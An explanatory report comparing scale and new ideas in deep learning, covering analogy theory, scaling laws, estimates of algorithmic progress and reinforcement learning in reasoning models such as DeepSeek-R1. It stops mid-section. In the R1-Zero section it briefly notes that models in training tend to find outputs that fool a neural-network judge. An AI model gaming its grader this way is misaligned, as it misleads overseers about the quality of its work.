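# Human analogy and hierarchy in deep learning: more scale or new ideas?

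## What is in dispute, and the terms it depends on

Deep learning is a way of building software by training a network of many layers of simple numerical units. The network produces an output, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units (the weights) to reduce the error in that output. For a long time, such networks were poor at two things that people do easily. People notice that a new situation works like a quite different one they already know, and they reuse that knowledge. They also break an object or a problem into parts that have parts of their own. They need only a handful of examples to do either, and sometimes only one.

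Neural networks have become much better at analogy and at handling hierarchy, and over the same years engineers have made them far larger and trained them on far more data. People disagree about what to conclude from this. Some think the same algorithms will close the remaining gap with humans if they get more computation and data. Others think the algorithms lack something that still has to be invented. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount of it arises because "hierarchy" and "new idea" each have several meanings.

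### Analogy

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out an early theory of how people understand analogies. She describes a situation by its objects, their attributes and their relations. An attribute is a statement about one object (the sun is yellow), while a relation is a statement about two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). An analogy carries knowledge from a familiar situation, the base, to another one, the target. The listener pairs the objects in the two situations, drops the attributes and tries to keep the relations.

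Her smallest example is the arithmetic analogy "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4". Only the relation "twice as great" carries over, so how much 3 resembles 2 doesn't matter. The analogy would be no worse with 200 and 400 in place of 2 and 4, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

The comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system takes more work, because some relations carry over and others don't:

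| Solar system | Kind of statement | Carries over to the atom? |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | No |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Relation | Yes, for electron and nucleus |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Relation | Yes |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Relation | No |
| The sun's pull causes the planet to revolve | Relation between relations | Yes |

In the analogy, people keep "more massive than" but drop "hotter than", although the two relations have the same form. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, which is that people prefer relations belonging to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution constrain one another. If the planet were heavier than the sun, for example, the sun would revolve around the planet. Temperature is not part of that system, so people leave it out.

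These rules use only the form of the statements, not their content. But they start from a description that somebody has already divided into objects and relations. A neural network receives pixels or text and has to find the objects and relations before it can map them. People are not uniformly good at analogy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Analogy* lists two findings from problem-solving research: people often fail to recall a relevant earlier case that is demonstrably in their memory, and what they do recall tends to share surface features with the new case. Other researchers later disputed both findings.

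### Two meanings of hierarchical learning

"Hierarchical learning" can mean learning how parts nest inside larger parts, or learning how a goal splits into subgoals. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) has a good example of each.

A handwritten character consists of pen strokes, each stroke consists of simpler movements, and relations between the strokes determine where they join. After seeing an unfamiliar character once, a person can recognize it in someone else's handwriting, draw a new copy and identify its strokes.

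Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, is the example of a large goal that splits into a series of subgoals. The player builds an igloo by jumping onto moving ice floes, each of which adds a piece if it is active, and must then reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

Frostbite also shows how easily one can credit a machine with dividing a task into subgoals when it did not. The game awards points for every active floe, so a network that learns from the score gets its subgoals from the game's designers. Without those points, Lake and colleagues observe, the network would have to act at random until it happened to complete an igloo. People beat the networks of the time by a wide margin in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are sparse.

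The layers of a deep network also form a kind of hierarchy. In networks that recognize objects, early layers respond to edges and later ones to textures, then parts, then whole objects. Lake and colleagues grant that this gives a network "at least a limited notion of compositionality", meaning the ability to build new things from familiar parts. Whether it gives enough is still an open question, so the existence of layers doesn't settle the dispute.

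### Gradient training and the scaling law

The usual training procedure is gradient descent. The computer calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error (the gradient gives these directions), adjusts all the weights slightly to match, and repeats with the next batch of data. A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its error, called the loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

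How the loss falls as models grow is surprisingly regular. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to more than 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
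- E = 1.69 is the floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and even an ideal predictor would have this loss.
- A/N^α, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B/D^β, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the extra loss that comes from limited training data.

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs (arithmetic operations), so the same amount of compute can train a large network on little data or a smaller one on more. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the loss formula predicts 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Its successor, Chinchilla, used about the same compute with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a lower predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

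The published constants are flawed because the original fitting program stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for print added to the error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. These values look better because they imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio the DeepMind team used for Chinchilla and got from its two other methods. The published constants imply about 70.

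Halving both reducible terms takes about 90 times the compute with the published constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones, a difference that matters to anyone hoping to reach a goal by scaling. With either set, returns diminish steadily but never reach zero.

The formula predicts the average error over a large body of text. It has no term for analogy or subgoals, so a drop from 1.99 to 1.94 could include a large improvement in either, or none. Its constants, including the exponents, describe one training method. A better method changes them, while more compute only raises N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues urge future work to raise the exponents.

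### Four kinds of change

It helps to sort improvements by how much of the method they replace.

- Scaling means more compute, more data or a larger network, with the method unchanged.
- A refinement changes one component and leaves the overall design alone. Chinchilla's engineers replaced Gopher's optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, with a variant that reached a lower loss in their tests.
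- A new design is a new architecture, training stage or surrounding program that still relies on gradient-trained networks. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, combined such networks with a search through possible moves.
- A new principle is a way of learning that does not rest on gradient-trained networks at all.

A handwriting program by Lake and two co-authors is a rare example of a new principle. It represents each character as a small procedure for drawing it, and learns by searching for the procedure most likely to have produced the image. After practice on five alphabets, about 150 characters, it matched people at recognizing a new character from one example. The best networks with the same practice made errors 23% of the time, against 4% for people. Six times the practice data narrowed that gap, but the networks' error rate was still two to three times the human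 one. Lake and his co-authors concede, though, that they built in some of the structure the program relies on, whereas a person might have learned it.

It is harder to agree on whether the transformer was a new idea. In this 2017 architecture, each token draws directly on other tokens through attention, a learned weighting of which tokens matter to which. The earlier standard was the LSTM, a recurrent network published in 1997 that reads text one token at a time. Someone can reasonably call the transformer a new idea because the architecture was different and people had to think of it. But it is also reasonable to disagree, because attention was already in use for machine translation by 2015, and Lake and colleagues, writing before the transformer existed, listed attention among the ingredients that engineers were borrowing from psychology. On this view, the transformer is an effective way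 to use compute, still trained by gradient descent.

These two people agree about the history but disagree about whether a new design counts as an idea or only a new principle does. Researchers can usefully measure how much extra compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, but the result won't settle what counts as an idea. In this report, the transformer is a new design, and "do we need new ideas?" becomes two questions that may have different answers: whether we need new designs, and whether we need new principles.

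### The two positions as first stated

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay, is the best-known argument for compute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward), looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, then progress stalls, and eventually a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In chess, deep search defeated Kasparov in 1997 while specialists were still trying to encode human understanding. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision.

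He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. The computation available during a single research project is roughly constant, so expert knowledge looks like the only way to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that general methods outperform expert knowledge. He names search and learning as two general methods that seem to scale without limit.

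The essay is persuasive as history, though Sutton chose the cases and does not count the general methods that had plenty of compute and still failed. He also concedes more than the essay's reputation suggests. He writes that success came when computation had become plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means is what the other side calls having an idea.

Lake and colleagues had made the opposing case three years earlier; the journal version appeared in 2017. They argue that human learning depends on ingredients that the networks of the time mostly lacked: an intuitive grasp of physical objects, an intuitive grasp of other agents and their goals, knowledge of causes, the reuse of parts in new combinations, and the ability to get better at learning. Some hope that enough data and compute would produce all this unaided, but they write that "we are not sure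 it is a realistic one". Their reason is that gradient descent adjusts the weights inside an architecture that researchers have fixed in advance. Evolution could try out different brain structures over millions of years, with many dead ends, but in deep learning the researchers have to do this themselves.

Lake and colleagues accept the objection that people bring years of experience to a new task while the network brings none. They say this is their point, because a machine that learns like a person must also bring rich prior knowledge to a new task. They take no position on whether that knowledge is innate or learned, and they expect that deep learning could absorb the ingredients they propose. They are therefore calling for new designs far more than for a new principle, which puts them closer to Sutton than one might expect. They disagree with him most sharply about what to build in. Sutton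 thinks programmers should leave the machine to discover space, objects and multiple agents, whereas Lake and colleagues regard building in an infant's grasp of such things as a reasonable way to start.

Neither text can settle the matter in general, but particular cases can be informative if we ask, for each one, what gap somebody measured, what narrowed it, and what kind of change that was.

The game Frostbite shows why the order matters. DeepMind's original game-playing network trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after two hours of practice. Within about a year, better reuse of stored experience raised that figure to 83%, and more efficient sharing of parameters raised it to 96%. These refinements nearly closed the gap in final score but barely narrowed the gap in speed of learning. After two hours of play, the 83% network was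 still below 3.5%, while random play earns about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video, then matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes. That was an informal trial with two motivated players, but the difference is too large for a better experiment to have erased it.

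## How much old algorithms gain from modern compute and data

Researchers can test an old algorithm fairly directly by rebuilding it, training it with more compute or data than its inventors had, and measuring how much of the gap to a current system it closes. They can also do the reverse, keeping the old network small and replacing its methods with modern ones. Researchers have done both with a network that reads digits, and something close to both with language models. The results are easy to misread because a method that helps very little in a small network can help a great deal in a large one.

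### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read the handwritten digits in zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

His copy isn't exact. The original images are probably lost, so he took replacements from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and shrank them to the old size. He also had to guess some of the network's connections, which the 1989 paper doesn't specify. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with the 102 errors LeCun's team reported, and he uses the 82 errors as the baseline for all his comparisons.

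The faster computer shortened training but did not reduce those 82 errors, because the same network trained on the same images makes much the same mistakes. Karpathy therefore tried modern methods on the old data, then more data with the old method, and finally both.

| Method | Training images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern output layer and error measure | 7,291 | 87 |
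| The same, plus a modern optimizer | 7,291 | 72 |
| The same, plus copies of the images shifted by a pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| The same, plus dropout and a simpler activation function | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 method | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the modern methods | 50,000 | 24 |

(Dropout switches off random units during training, which makes it harder for a network to memorize its examples.)

Together, the modern methods removed about 60% of the errors, while seven times the data removed about a third. But the methods are all refinements. The network still has a few layers and still learns by gradient descent, so the larger gain is not clear evidence that new ideas matter more than scale.

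The refinements needed extra compute, though. With the shifted images and dropout, Karpathy had to go through the training set 80 times instead of 23, which would have increased the training time on the Sun workstation from three days to nearly 12. He also tried extra passes with the original method, but they made no substantial difference, so the additional compute was useful only after somebody had thought of dropout and shifted images.

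Training on more data would also have required much more computing time in 1989. The modern run with the old method made 100 passes over 50,000 images, about 30 times as many image presentations as the original training. That would have taken about three months on the original workstation.

After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a miniature image transformer with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, but couldn't get it to match the older design. The original training took roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOPs, and at that scale today's dominant architecture gave no advantage. He concluded that further gains would probably have required a larger network and so a bigger computer. That is likely right, but he didn't train a larger network, so his exercise doesn't show how much the 1989 design would have improved with modern compute.

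### Pricing an idea in compute

Language-model researchers quantify this kind of comparison with the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute a new method needs to match an old one's performance. If the old method takes 10^18 FLOPs to reach some loss and the new one takes 2.5 × 10^17, the gain is 4. They usually assume that the gains from separate innovations multiply, so they calculate each innovation's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

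The estimate that most later work argues with comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They trained no old networks. Instead they collected results for more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a version of the scaling law in which parameters and data count for more with every year that passes:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

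Here Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. The scaling law uses these "effective" numbers in place of the actual N and D. The estimates of a and b therefore include any improvement that N and D can't account for, whatever its real cause.

On this fit, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* has a much wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and his co-authors call this a naive extrapolation and note that they don't observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

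Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which is a little under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A second calculation averages each factor's contribution to performance over the different orders in which one could add the factors. By that method, 60–95% of the improvement came from larger models and more data, and 5–40% from better algorithms. For the step from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer, 79% of the improvement came from the transformer having more parameters.

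The method behind this apparent support for scaling has a serious weakness, because it treats every team publishing on a given date as equally good at building models. If teams with better algorithms tended to use less data, data would look less useful than it is, and the fit would attribute some of its effect to the publication date. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) formalizes this problem. The method calculates the rate of progress by dividing by the payoff from data, so underestimating the payoff inflates the rate. The exponent for that payoff is around 0.04 in the observational data. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed find much higher values (0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit), and Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the published rate is about nine times too high.

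Cutting a growth rate ninefold shrinks the total far more than cutting the total itself ninefold. If the cut in the rate applied to the whole estimate, a threefold gain per year would fall to about 1.13-fold, and the total gain would fall from 22,000-fold to about threefold. That can't be right either, since later experiments directly measured larger gains, but it shows how little evidence supports the 22,000 figure.

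In a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, one of the study's authors reviews the available estimates and calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The error bars across the studies he compares run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, which now includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he says it could easily change.

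### LSTMs against transformers

An experiment avoids the selection problem because the same people train both networks on the same text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with LSTMs and transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs had up to about 20 million. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, for each type of network. They also built a "retro" transformer, reversing four later improvements to separate their value from that of the architecture.

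The best results of each type followed a simple curve:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

C is training compute in FLOPs, and 1.9 is the estimated floor for the loss on this text. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls toward that floor as compute grows.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The transformer's compute saving over the LSTM grows with scale because the two have different exponents. If the exponents were equal, the transformer would save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Setting their losses equal and solving for compute gives a gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or roughly C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. Gundlach's team measured a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The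 LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the lower loss as to reach the higher one.

The later refinements did much less. Most changes to a single component saved less than half the compute, and several saved almost nothing. The four changes that separate the modern transformer from the retro one gave a combined gain of 1.33 based on the fitted curves, or 2.7 based on individual training runs. The combined gain would have been 3.55 if the separate gains multiplied, as people usually assume. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in the Model T because the surrounding parts no longer suit it, so judging engines this way would give the new engine too much credit.

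They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Step | Gain at 2023 scale | Kind of change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | New design | Extrapolation from small runs |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | Refinement | Calculation from the Chinchilla formula |
| Everything else | about 2.6 | Mostly mixture-of-experts | Small runs and earlier literature |
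| Total | 3,360 | | |

The second row is the switch to Chinchilla's allocation of compute from an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues, which put too much compute into parameters. The gain of 3.7 is approximate because the calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, not the corrected ones. Mixture-of-experts is a version of the transformer that uses only some of its weights for each token. The team took the gain of 2 for this step from other papers. On a logarithmic scale, the move to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent steps together account for 88%.

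The 352 is an extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs by the usual counting rule, some 60,000 times less than the budget to which the team extended the curve. Over that distance, a small error in the slope changes the result greatly. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while requiring the altered curve to match the loss they had measured at 10^16 FLOPs, the total of 3,360 became anything from 485 to 35,860. Without that requirement, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The wider range includes curves that miss the team's own data, so it is less worrying than it looks, but even the narrower one spans a factor of 74.

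The curves fit the measurements closely, so most of the uncertainty is about whether LSTMs could scale better than these experiments show. Engineers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, but there is very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning at every size might give LSTMs a better exponent. As a precedent, they cite a simple optimizer that was long thought unsuitable for transformers but performed nearly as well as the standard one once researchers found the right settings. They also left out later LSTM variants.

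The length of the text matters too. The experiment used passages of 128 tokens. The LSTM's error signal reached back only 32 tokens, which may have handicapped the LSTM. But Ho and colleagues had warned that short passages can hide much of what a transformer is good at, because transformers may cope better with long ones. The first effect would overstate the transformer's advantage and the second would understate it, and the experiment can't show which is larger.

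Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work on speech by Droppo and Elibol, which also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. But they also cite studies in which the architecture barely changed the scaling exponent. On balance, the transformer's advantage very probably grows with scale, but its size at 2023 budgets is very uncertain.

### How one idea can look like steady invention

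Ho's team also estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. (Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a 60-fold estimate, but the nearest figure in the 2024 paper is 61, which is Hernandez and Brown's result for translation.) The estimate is low largely because of the equation's form. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer cuts the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. Under that assumption, the gain barely changes with scale, rising from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOPs to 7.2 at 10^25. If the transformer's advantage does grow with scale, only the yearly rates a and b in the equation can reflect that growth.

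*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a thought experiment about this, in which engineers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute for seven years. As the models get bigger, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold. A method like Ho's would record an extra tenfold of algorithmic progress, even though nobody improved an algorithm during those seven years.

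Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with real estimates. As mixture-of-experts transformers get larger over time, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of 2, which is a growth rate of zero. Both descriptions are correct, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless one knows which old algorithm is the reference.

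Even the constant gain of 2 may be too simple. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts in which the advantage keeps growing with compute. One reports a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOPs and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOPs. The estimates disagree, but both suggest that Gundlach's team undercounted the innovations that depend on scale.

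The usual economic model treats capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms can always substitute for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T. In the alternative, improving A helps only until A reaches T, so if T stops growing, capability can't exceed T². The paper treats Gundlach's results as conclusive against the usual model, which seems too strong for experiments on such small networks. Observational data can't settle the question either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tracks how much less compute later models needed to reach earlier capabilities, had too few suitable starting models to test whether those savings depend on scale.

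### What better data contributed

The "everything else" in these estimates leaves out most of the changes in training data, and Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better data from better use of data. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that separates the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs.

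They couldn't compare losses, because a loss depends on the text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of progress gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. It was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while 12.0 × 3.7 is about 44.

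Whether data counts as "better" depends partly on the test. Training on the Pile, a text collection, gave worse results than training on the 2019 text, although the Pile is bigger and more varied. Patel and Han suspect that its patents, legal opinions and scientific papers are little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. They also expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. Forethought cites a study that finds that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all.

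Some data improvements also rely on compute used to train another model. In a technique called distillation, engineers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, known as the teacher. Epoch AI's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the small model, but the teacher had to be trained first, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that took.

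A rough check in dollars fits this picture. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy's later program nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, some 600 times less. The LessWrong post suggests one way to split the 600:

- cheaper hardware, 6
- better data, 8
- better learning algorithms, 5
- better use of the hardware, 2.5

The split is a guess by someone who admits having no experience training language models, but it shows that a 600-fold saving doesn't require a 600-fold better algorithm.

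### Why the numbers differ

The gains in these studies range from 3.7 to 22,000, and most of that spread comes from differences in what each team measured.

| Estimate | Starting point | Measure | Scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Models of 2014 | Prediction of text | Historical trend to 2023 | 22,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | LSTM | Prediction of text | About 10^15 FLOPs | 7.9 |
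| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | LSTM | Prediction of text | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | 3,360 |
| Patel and Han, recipes | GPT-2 | Ten benchmarks | 10^19 FLOPs | 3.7 |
| Patel and Han, data | Text collection of 2019 | Ten benchmarks | 10^19 FLOPs | 12.0 |

Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment leaves out the largest step in Gundlach's account, the move to the transformer. The gain of 3.7 they found for recipes is compatible with a gain of hundreds for the architecture that all the recipes share. Gundlach's team trained every network on the same text, so it could not have detected a gain from better data.

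The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data or a small error in the exponents could explain it, or Ho's total could be too high. With uncertainties this large, the near agreement of the two totals is weak confirmation.

### Compute, and something to spend it on

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group invented the LSTM, describes the history of the field largely as one of old ideas that became practical once hardware was cheap enough. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, recalls that in the early 2000s his group's LSTMs learned languages that traditional models could not. Computation then had to become 1,000 times cheaper, and by 2017 Google and Facebook were both using pairs of LSTMs for translation. Schmidhuber is not a neutral source, and the LSTM had also been refined by then. Still, it is a good example of an algorithm that became far more useful mainly because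 people could afford to run it.

The same history also suggests that the LSTM lacked more than compute. According to Schmidhuber, by 2016 LSTMs used more than a quarter of the computing power that Google's data centers devoted to running trained networks. The transformer replaced them even though they were an established technology at one of the richest companies in the world.

The scaling side can reply that the transformer would have helped far less without the growth in compute, and the measurements support this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOPs, a decade of better algorithms gave a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold gain that Moore's law alone would give over ten years.

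The reply is weaker at 2023 scale. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so if the figure of 352 is right, an LSTM builder would have needed about four extra years of that growth to match an early transformer. The wait would lengthen over time because the transformer's advantage keeps growing. FLOPs understate the LSTM's disadvantage, because an LSTM has to read its text in order, which makes it hard to spread the training over many chips. Ho and colleagues suggest that part of the transformer's value is that it gives engineers a convenient way to use a lot of compute. Patel and Han think the same is true of many later changes to the recipe.

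Both readings are therefore partly right. Most of the progress in predicting text needed scale, and most of the algorithmic progress came from a single new design, with small contributions from many refinements. None of this required a new learning principle, since every network in these experiments learns by gradient descent. These studies also don't cover the gains from reinforcement learning on language models, which account for much of the progress since.

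The implications for analogy and hierarchy are less clear. An LSTM with several hundred times the compute might match a transformer's average loss and still be worse at reusing a pattern from one part of a long text in another. Passages of 128 tokens can contain few such patterns, and none of these teams set out to test this ability.

Researchers looking for the next architecture usually try new ideas on small networks first. At that size, a design with a better scaling exponent may look ordinary or even bad, as the miniature transformer did in Karpathy's digit reader. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute can prevent people from finding good ideas as well as from using them. Forethought is more hopeful, arguing that growing compute budgets make such ideas hard to miss. By now even a poorly built transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM by so much that its builder would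 almost certainly notice.

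## Reasoning models: an old learning rule applied to large language models

Since 2024, developers have produced what they call reasoning models by adding a second stage of training after next-token prediction. OpenAI's o1 was the first. Before answering, these models write out their working, called a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens and often includes checks and new attempts.

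Engineers begin with a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. They give it problems, let it write several complete answers to each, score the answers, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the rule for adjusting the weights dates from 1992.

### The 1992 rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks whose outputs are partly random. Such a network receives a score for what it did, but nobody tells it what it should have done. When one score arrives after k steps, each weight w changes by

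Δw = α × (r − b) × [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(k)]

- α is the learning rate.
- r is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards.
- e(t) is the derivative of the log-probability of the output at step t with respect to w. It gives the direction in which to move w to make that output more likely.

In a language model, each step is a token and the k steps make up a whole answer. The rule makes all of the answer's tokens more likely if the answer scores above the baseline, and less likely if it scores below.

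Williams proved that these changes, on average, follow the gradient of the expected reward. The expected reward is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all possible outputs y, where p(y) is the probability of y. Only p depends on the weights, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of ln p. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore the average of r × (gradient of ln p) over outputs that the network produces, so one can estimate it by sampling. Subtracting b from an output's reward leaves this average unchanged, provided b doesn't depend on that output, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

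The proof does not require differentiating the reward, so any program that returns a number can supply it, including one that compares an answer with the answer key. However, the rule gives every token in an answer the same credit. When an answer is correct, the rule reinforces its useless detours along with its useful steps, and it takes many samples to separate the two.

### Comparing answers to the same question

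*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a version called group relative policy optimization. The standard method before it trained a second network, usually of similar size, to predict the reward and serve as the baseline. DeepSeek's version drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The advantage of answer i, which takes the place of r − b, is

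A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
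|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If every answer is wrong, as in the first row, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which breaks Williams's condition on the baseline, but this only shrinks each difference to seven-eighths of what it would be if the answer were compared with the mean of the other seven. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger departure because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail. Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can raise the training objective by changing an answer's probability, and the other penalizes the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself.

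### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek's cleanest test was R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to reinforcement learning without training on worked solutions in between. The base model was a mixture-of-experts transformer trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to keeping the working and the answer in the required format. A program checked mathematical answers by rule and ran code against test cases. The team avoided using a neural network as the judge because models in training tend to find outputs that fool it.

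Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches. Part of the rise in accuracy came from allowing longer answers, because accuracy and length both jumped when the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

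R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. The released model, R1, therefore went through more training stages, beginning with thousands of readable examples, and scored 79.8% on the same contest. The extra stages improved its general usefulness far more than its mathematics.

In Frostbite, the game's points mark the subgoals. R1-Zero learned to split problems into steps even though it received only a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long. This ability probably came largely from the base model, whose training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. According to DeepSeek, the text also included some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

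### Does the training add abilities?

If the base model could already split problems into steps, reinforcement learning may only have made it do so more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models more attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They estimated it from n attempts at each problem, c of them correct, as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k of those attempts picked at random include a correct one. A model that has learned something new should solve problems that its base model misses even after hundreds of attempts.

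They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, using six sets of mathematics problems and up to 1,024 attempts. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and generally overtook them. In one experiment the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others:

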